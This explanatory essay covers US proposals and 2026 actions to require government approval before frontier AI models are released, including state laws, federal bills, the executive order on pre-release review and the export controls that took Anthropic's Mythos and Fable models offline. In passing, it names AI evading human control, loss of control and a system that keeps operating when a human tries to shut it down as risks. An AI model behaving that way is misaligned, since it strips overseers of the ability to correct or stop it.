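# Government approval before the release of frontier AI models, and the rules that decide which developers need it

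## What prior approval means and how it differs from other controls

Prior approval means that a developer may not release an AI model until a public authority permits it. Medicines reach the market this way, and since 2023 some legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed the same for the most capable AI models. As of early December 2026, no federal or state law in the United States required prior approval. Three states had passed laws that require large developers to disclose how they manage risk, and federal officials were examining some models before release under voluntary agreements, but neither lets officials block a release. Several bills in Congress would give them that power.

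### The basic terms

The proposals concern *frontier models*. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined these as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model, such as the ones behind chatbots, learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Their examples of danger included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition does not require proof that a model is dangerous, because they wanted precautions to begin before anyone knew. They left out narrow models, such as one that designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws should handle those. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

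The *developer* is the company that trains the model, not the businesses that may build products on it. Training produces a set of *weights*, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Release* means making the model available outside the company. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a chatbot or a programming interface, which allows it to add safeguards later or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*, and nobody can then recall the copies.

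Developers do not always control which of these happens. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. Releases can also be partial. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its Mythos model only a restricted release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A statute whose requirements depend on "release" has to say which of these events counts.

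*Internal use* is a developer's use of its own model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Companies test models on staff and paid workers, and a company might keep a model to itself and sell only what the model helps to invent. A rule that applies at release does not cover internal use, even though thieves can steal an unreleased model.

Since nobody can test a model before it exists, lawmakers have looked for something they can measure earlier. They usually choose *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This is a total, not a speed. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that this level might exceed the compute used to train any model up to 2023. They offered compute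 only as a first approximation, because better data and better algorithms can also bring a model to the frontier.

### The range of controls

Prior approval sits towards the strong end of a range of things a government can do about a frontier model.

| Control | What the state can do |
|---|---|
| Published safety reports | Require the developer to publish its safety plans and risk assessments, and penalise it if it does not |
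| Incident reporting | Require the developer to tell officials about serious failures within a deadline |
| Outside audit | Require the developer to let an independent evaluator check its compliance |
| Pre-release access | Examine the model before release and give advice, with no formal power to refuse |
| Prior approval | Keep the model from release until an authority has said yes |
| Emergency suspension | Stop a model, released or not, after an official finding of serious danger |
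| Ban | Forbid a class of models, or the work that leads to them |

The first three controls leave the decision to release with the developer. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before deploying it, including its intended uses and restrictions. Publishing the report fulfills that duty. Developers report incidents only after they happen, within 72 hours in New York and by a deadline that varies with the incident's severity in California. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan may have no say over any particular model.

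Pre-release access lets officials see the model itself. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement of this kind, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can still release its model if it dislikes the government's findings.

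The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would go further by requiring a limited form of prior approval. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and could generally deploy it only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. The requirement is limited because a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

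Under an emergency suspension power, developers may release a model unless the government stops them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower version of this power. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

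The table ranks suspension above approval because suspension can apply to models already in use and models that never leave the company. Prior approval is stricter when evidence is missing. It makes every release unlawful until the government approves it, so a lack of evidence counts against the developer. Under a suspension power, developers can lawfully release models until the government intervenes, which an official can't do without evidence. A company with a borderline model would therefore much prefer to face a suspension power. One statute can include both powers, since a model that passed review may later turn out to be dangerous.

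At the strictest end, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligent systems. The bill defines these by several criteria, including the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

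### Approving a model and licensing a developer

People often use "licensing" for two different things. An authority can approve a product, as a drug regulator does with each new medicine, or it can license a company, as a banking regulator does. Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote that a government could license "either the activity or the entity", but they did not settle which.

Approving each model requires a new decision for every release, and a refusal blocks only that model. Licensing the company requires fewer decisions and lets the authority examine things that no test of a single model would reveal, such as security against theft or the independence of the safety staff. But a licensed company might then release model after model without further review. Losing the licence would put the whole business at risk, so officials might hesitate to revoke it.

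A government can also require approval for both companies and their AI systems. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a published framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require every AI company to hold a public charter and seek reapproval every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear how many firms would need a charter.

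A government can require a licence for release or for development, which includes training. Anderljung and colleagues thought a release licence alone might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm, because a model could be stolen or used internally without being released. A development licence could require a company to secure its weights and assess the risks before it starts a training run. They pointed to American precedents for requiring permission this early. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspection. The Sanders–Casar bill would also require permission for development. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes it as in effect a permit system for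 advanced AI work, under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would decide what counts as "advanced".

### The licensing proposals of 2023

The idea came to wide public notice on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The agency could also revoke licences. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, proposed something closer to approval of models. He wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and a monitoring agency that could recall products.

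At the hearing, senators from both parties, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Others thought it was much too soon. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published that week, said the proposal to license foundation models was not ready.

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared two months later and set out the idea more carefully. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though a note said that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. The paper proposed starting with safety standards, which hardly existed at the time, then giving regulators ways to see what developers were doing, and then enforcing the standards, with licensing as one option alongside voluntary certification and fines. It said licensing was warranted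 only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also raised concerns that rules might become fixed too early and that regulators might have too little expertise to stand up to the companies they oversee.

Congress passed no licensing law, and OpenAI's public position changed. In May 2025 Altman told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier testimony.

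### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

California came closest to a strong rule. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the state senate 32 to 1 in 2024. The June 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and build a way to shut the model down completely. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

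Under the bill, the developer would have judged its own model, and the attorney general could have sued if the judgement was bad. This was not a licensing scheme, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said in its analysis, though people sometimes remember it as one. One clause of the June version came close to indirect approval. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model.

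The legislature passed an amended bill in August despite opposition from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting more to whom it covered than to how strict it was. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a threshold based on cost and computation would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

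Newsom then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, also by Wiener. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Under all three laws, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it and reports incidents. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls this the same core regulatory template. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that California trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold most of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies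 the means to check what the companies claim.

Illinois goes furthest, as the first state to require an independent third party to audit a large developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), though this duty starts only in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both before the governors signed them. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while those close to existing industry practice have become law. None of the three laws requires a developer to obtain permission before releasing a model.

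The federal debate is less settled. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The competing proposals differ on whether to require approval at all, since disclosure, audits and a power of emergency suspension might be enough at lower cost. They also differ on which developers would need approval. A rule for every developer would cover university laboratories and small start-ups. Limiting the rule to a few developers requires a written test to identify them, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over such a test.

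## Reasons for and against requiring approval before release

Most products can be sold without prior approval. People injured by a product can sue for damages, which gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand. Supporters of prior approval think relying on lawsuits would fail for frontier models. They argue that some of the harm could be irreversible, that nobody can recall published weights, that a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, and that a developer knows far more about its model than the public does. Opponents dispute some of these claims, but more often they argue that a review would cost too much or find too little.

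### Harm that nobody can undo

Victims of a chemical plant explosion can draw on insurance, bonds and compensation funds. An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that these all assume money can make up for the damage afterwards, and that this is not true of a catastrophe. It concludes that only control in advance works, meaning licensing, independent testing and a legal power to stop the activity.

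The case for requiring approval before release is clearest for models with published weights, since nobody can recall them. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it, but might do so only after attackers had used it. Regulators of other products have also found it hard to act once a product is on sale. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has most power before a drug goes on sale, when the company needs the agency's agreement to earn anything from it. After that, the agency's ability to act and its record of success both drop significantly.

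Delaying a release can also cause irreversible harm. A model that finds software flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic wanted to let more companies use the model for defence and the White House refused. If those companies are attacked through flaws that Mythos would have found, the refusal will have caused some of the damage it was meant to prevent.

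Officials have reason to fear approving a dangerous model more than delaying a useful one. If a model they approved causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved it, whereas the people who would have benefited from a model held back for three months may never find out. The history of drug regulation supports this, and economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) recounts part of it. In 1961 and 1962, reports came from Europe of deformed babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Congress tightened the law anyway and removed the 180-day limit on the agency's decisions.

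Foreign competition weakens the argument about weights in particular, because an American authority that stops an American company from publishing a model cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one that is just as capable. The value of a refusal depends on how far behind the foreign developers are. If they are a year behind, a refusal could give hospitals and power companies a year to prepare, but it would achieve very little if they are only a month behind. Common Dreams responds that countries solve this kind of problem with inspected treaties, as they did for nuclear weapons, and that AI is easier to inspect than most technologies because the best chips come from a few factories. However, the essay also says that Washington has not offered Beijing a verifiable agreement.

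### Damages that a company cannot pay

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out economists' standard way of judging when lawsuits are enough and when safety regulation is better. The choice depends on four factors: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

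Invented numbers can illustrate the point about payment. A company is worth $50 billion, and its product could do $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $100 million would lower the chance of this damage by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society (0.001 × $1 trillion), so the company ought to take it. But the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it has, so the precaution is worth only $50 million to the company. If it considered only its own finances, it would not spend the $100 million.

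Lawsuits are also uncertain to succeed. Victims of a cyberattack, for example, would have to show that the attacker used a particular model and that the model made a difference. The AI Now Institute calls proving liability and causation significant barriers in AI cases.

This is a strong argument for doing something besides relying on lawsuits, but it doesn't single out prior approval. Lawmakers could instead require developers to carry insurance or set money aside. Common Dreams wants them to do that as well as license developers. The argument also applies with most force to small developers, which have the least to lose, while many proposals exempt small developers. Anthropic, whose planned share offering would reportedly value it near $2 trillion, could pay for far more damage than a start-up could, at least on paper. (After a catastrophe its shares might not be worth much.)

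Extending the rules to start-ups would also put them at a disadvantage, because a large company can spread the cost of an approval over many more customers. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms as drug rules grew stricter. A costly approval process could similarly protect the leading AI developers from competition, even if nobody intended it to.

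In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that neither liability nor safety regulation is always better and that using them together is generally best. If that is right, a developer that obtains approval should still have to pay when its model does harm.

### What developers know and officials do not

Customers can't tell whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen, though its developer can at least run tests. Supporters of approval argue that an expert authority should therefore check on the public's behalf.

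In Shavell's analysis, though, a company's better knowledge can also count in favour of liability. He argued that regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information. A company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to choose its precautions, while a poorly informed authority may demand the wrong ones. So the fact that developers know more than the public supports prior approval only if the authority can learn what the developers know.

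Requiring approval may be a good way to get developers to produce evidence about their models. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now Institute's project, has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell its drug without evidence will produce the evidence. Fines are a weaker incentive, because large technology companies often budget for them.

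Approval is difficult to apply to AI because AI has no equivalent of a clinical trial, which measures a defined effect on a defined group of patients. AI Now Institute concluded that the FDA's approach best suits particular uses of AI, such as a tool for diagnosing one disease, and may be intractable for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. A model might pass every test and then do something harmful that the tests didn't cover. The regulator would then have delayed the release and perhaps also persuaded people that the model was safe.

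Weak tests also make political abuse easier. Without an agreed standard for passing, officials can refuse a model because they dislike the company, or approve one in return for a favour. Both critics and supporters of licensing worry about this. According to Mowshowitz, Neil Chilson, a long-standing critic of AI licensing, thinks informal decisions can be even worse than formal rules because they favour companies with connections. The essay in Common Dreams supports licensing but warns that no administration should be able to use it to extract concessions, such as unrestricted military access to models. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous models, warns that an approval law could also be challenged under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

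### A break-even example

Some of this disagreement is about how likely and how large the harm would be, how much of it a review would prevent, and how much delay would cost. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm if its developer releases it without a review. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a review that would prevent 60% of it is worth $600 million. If the review delays the release by 30 days, its benefit exceeds the cost of the delay only if each day costs society less than $20 million.

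If harm *H* has probability *p*, and a review prevents a share *e* of the expected harm but delays release by *d* days, the review breaks even when each day of delay costs *p* × *H* × *e* ÷ *d*. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Value of the review | Break-even cost of delay per day |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $0.6 billion | $20 million |
| Chance of harm is 0.01% | $0.06 billion | $2 million |
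| Chance of harm is 1% | $6 billion | $200 million |
| Harm is $10 trillion | $6 billion | $200 million |
| Review prevents 10% of the harm | $0.1 billion | $3.3 million |
| Review takes 7 days | $0.6 billion | $86 million |

People who disagree about the chance of harm by a factor of a hundred, which is common in arguments about AI, will also disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much delay to accept. Someone who gives equal odds to a 0.01% and a 1% chance should use the ordinary average, 0.505%, rather than the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and would accept a delay costing about $101 million a day. The high estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, even though it is only as likely as the low one.

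The cost of delay is almost as hard to estimate. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued in June 2026 that a frontier model earns back its cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period (quoted in Willison 2026). As a rough guide to scale, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, or about $142 million a day. If a delay left a seventh of that capacity idle, it would use up the whole $20 million. In practice the company would use the computers for other work and keep selling its older models. And if all its competitors had to wait 30 days too, they would not catch up any sooner, though a foreign competitor outside the rule might. Society's loss also differs from the company's. If a customer buys from a competitor during the delay, the company loses a sale but the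 customer may lose very little.

Two further changes to the example would weaken the case for approval. First, a review may refuse a safe model. A 1% chance of wrongly blocking a model worth $20 billion to the public has an expected cost of $0.2 billion, which lowers the break-even cost of delay to about $13 million a day. Second, the example compares approval with doing nothing, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, already examines models that several developers submit voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, this has not noticeably slowed releases. If voluntary testing already prevented 50% of the harm, mandatory approval would add only the last 10 percentage points, and 30 days of extra delay would be worthwhile only if each day cost less than $3.3 million. Nobody has measured either percentage.

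### Evidence from drugs and medical devices

There is better evidence from medicine, where the best-known estimate of the losses from requiring approval is Peltzman's study of the 1962 US drug law. The law required companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) a year in the twelve years up to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

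Other things might have caused the fall, so Peltzman built a model to estimate the number of new drugs that companies would have introduced under the old law. The model used the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available, and he fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole gap between that prediction and the actual number to the new law. As a check, he compared the United States with Britain. The United States had introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 between 1966 and 1971.

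A drop in new drugs is a loss only if some of the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman used prices and prescriptions to estimate consumer surplus, which is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for new drugs than they did pay. The surplus from each year's new drugs fell from $51.9 million to $9.9 million a year after the 1962 law. Since those drugs would stay in use for many years, he treated the $42 million difference as a permanent annual loss, which had a present value of $420 million at a 10% discount rate. He also checked whether the law had saved money by keeping useless drugs off the market. If doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before the law, they should have abandoned them as they gained experience. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had the same market share after four years as after one, about 8.3%. He concluded that the law's net effect was like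 a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critique of the study in the same journal. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to attempts to measure the effects of drug regulation. The study has obvious weaknesses. It fits a model with three explanatory variables to only 15 years of data, and it assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works, which is doubtful for any illness that often gets better by itself. Grabowski and Vernon claimed more cautiously that regulation had been a major factor in the rising cost and risk of drug development.

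The study has two limits as evidence about AI. Peltzman left drug safety out of the paper, so his figures do not include any deaths or injuries that the law prevented. His figures also measure the cost of adding proof of effectiveness and removing the FDA's deadline, not the cost of approval compared with a free market. Before 1962, companies already had to satisfy the FDA that a drug was safe, and the agency had 180 days to object. The American AI Security Act, which concerns security and gives the government a deadline, looks more like that older system, under which companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year.

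*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators still reviewed the vaccines, so this is evidence for making approval faster rather than abolishing it.

It is less clear whether quick reviews miss dangers. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA has promised decisions by set deadlines. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study of whether officials had been rushing. He compared drugs approved just before a deadline with the others, counting how many the FDA later withdrew or gave a black-box warning, its most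 serious kind. He first found that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had these problems, against 3% of the others. After the FDA pointed out errors in his data, he corrected the figures to 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226 (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more corrections could change the result. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli's *Time Enough for Safety* used cleaned data and additional controls to reanalyse a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and others, and found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and neither side of the dispute was entirely disinterested.

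Medical devices may be a closer comparison than drugs, because they vary more and regulators have less experience with each kind. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied American approvals of high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, from 1977 to 2007. The first device of its kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in review than the second. She estimated the cost of this delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. By contrast, the first drug in a market spent about a week less in review than the second.

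Stern found that the first device under a new FDA product code faced a delay even when the agency knew the underlying technology well, so officials' need to understand a new technology does not explain the delay (Stern, in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, 2014). The FDA sometimes assigns a new code because of a design change. It approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984, for example, and began putting some later designs under new codes in 1997. Later applicants got through review more quickly once the agency published objective guidelines on what to submit.

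Under a hastily built AI regime, the first model to reach a new level of ability would be in the same position as the first device in Stern's study. A 7.2-month delay would be longer than the few months in which, according to Ball, a model earns its money back. In the break-even example, a delay of that length would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about $2.7 million a day. Stern's result also suggests that regulators could reduce the delay by publishing the tests and the application form before requiring anyone to apply.

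Other studies of medical devices find both drawbacks and benefits. Stern found that small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of a kind. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA had deregulated with those it had not, and found that deregulation increased both the quantity and the quality of new technology, especially among small and inexperienced firms. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the European Union, where the requirements were looser. They found signs that the stricter American testing gave buyers valuable information about quality, though testing also raises costs and delays entry.

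### Who supports approval and who opposes it in 2026

The strongest demands come from advocates of licensing by statute. The Common Dreams essay asks Congress to bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public without a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, and the authorities could pause training. Executives who certified a model as safe without due care would be personally liable. The essay says that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them, but it gives no figures. Peltzman's results suggest that an industry can survive and still produce much less.

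In a June 2026 proposal, Anthropic also argued that transparency laws, which it still supports, are no longer sufficient. It wants the government to have legal authority "to block or deter" deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue and safeguards against misuse of the power. It is concerned about biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. It does not ask that every covered model get approval before release. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

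Mowshowitz would accept an approval requirement if the government designed it well. He wants it confined to the largest models of the leading companies, with formal procedures that are difficult to abuse, and he thinks such a regime may already be necessary. He expects a worse one because officials refused for years to prepare. He also concedes most of the drawbacks that opponents raise, including that the public would get the benefits of AI later and that well-connected companies would manipulate the process.

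Ball objects to government approval of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ramakrishnan argued that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Ball compares the administration, which had rejected AI licensing until Mythos appeared, to officials in an imagined country with a large drug industry and no FDA. The officials boast of not licensing drugs, and then a company announces a cancer cure that becomes lethal at a slightly higher dose. Ball told Lawfare in May that the executive branch had no clear legal authority to make vetting mandatory. According to SmarterX's summary, he proposes instead that government-certified auditors check whether each company follows its own published safety framework. He has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies that such a law would cover,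 to build a policy team.

Chilson rejects licensing more completely. In an article that the AI Now Institute quotes, he and Adam Thierer called it a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" that would threaten America's lead in computing. When newspapers reported in May that the White House was considering mandatory review, he said it would be a bad idea and he didn't expect it to happen.

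On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration has not always acted in line with this view. It had already refused to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos, and within a few weeks of his June order on voluntary review, officials had used the process to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models, according to Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

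## The United States federal reviews of 2026

At the start of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. By July, Anthropic had shut down its newest models because of a government order, and OpenAI had postponed the public launch of a model at the government's request. Officials did this without a new law from Congress, through private objections, a voluntary review process and export controls that they had never before applied to the use of an AI model.

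| Date (2026) | Step | Who decided | Criterion | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Objection to wider access to Mythos Preview | White House officials | Security, and computing power for government use | None | None reported |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count | Classified test of cyber ability | Up to 30 days of access | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
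| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | None | Anthropic negotiated; a customer sued |
| 26 June | Limited rollout of GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary | "Mythos-like" ability | None | None reported |
| About 1 August | Unpublished review framework | Officials from several agencies | Closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk | Up to 30 days of access | None reported |

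Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of a single later model, appeared in June.

### The objection to wider access for Mythos Preview

Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Anthropic feared that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws would endanger critical infrastructure if anyone could use it, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). It then proposed adding about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. On 30 April, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official had confirmed that the White House opposed the expansion.

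Officials opposed the expansion because of security concerns and because they wanted enough computing power for the government's own use of the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The second reason has more to do with the government's interests as a customer than with public safety. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was already negotiating to use Mythos Preview in federal agencies. At the same time, the Pentagon was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk. That dispute arose because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its software unconditionally, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

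Officials appear to have cited no statute and issued no written decision, so Anthropic was probably legally free to go ahead. But it had only just begun to repair its relations with the government and had a lot to lose by ignoring the objection. The Next Web described the company as "blocked" from expanding access.

### Executive Order 14409

While officials were objecting to Anthropic's plan, they were also consulting companies about a possible executive order. President Trump abandoned one draft in May. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says he reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. That draft would have given the government 90 days of access to each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.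 The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a process with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

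Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Many summaries describe this as 30 days before release, which can suggest release to the public, but the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else. It also does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming, set a standard for passing, or require officials to give the developer a decision.

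Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on section 3(c) in court.

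The software industry's first reactions were fairly positive. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", as quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said a voluntary process might give earlier warning of dangerous abilities, but that major developers could decline to take part or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would make those systems a target. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* predicted that taking part might be nearly compulsory in practice, since companies that stayed out would risk damage to their reputations and closer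 national security scrutiny.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released its new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both versions off for everyone.

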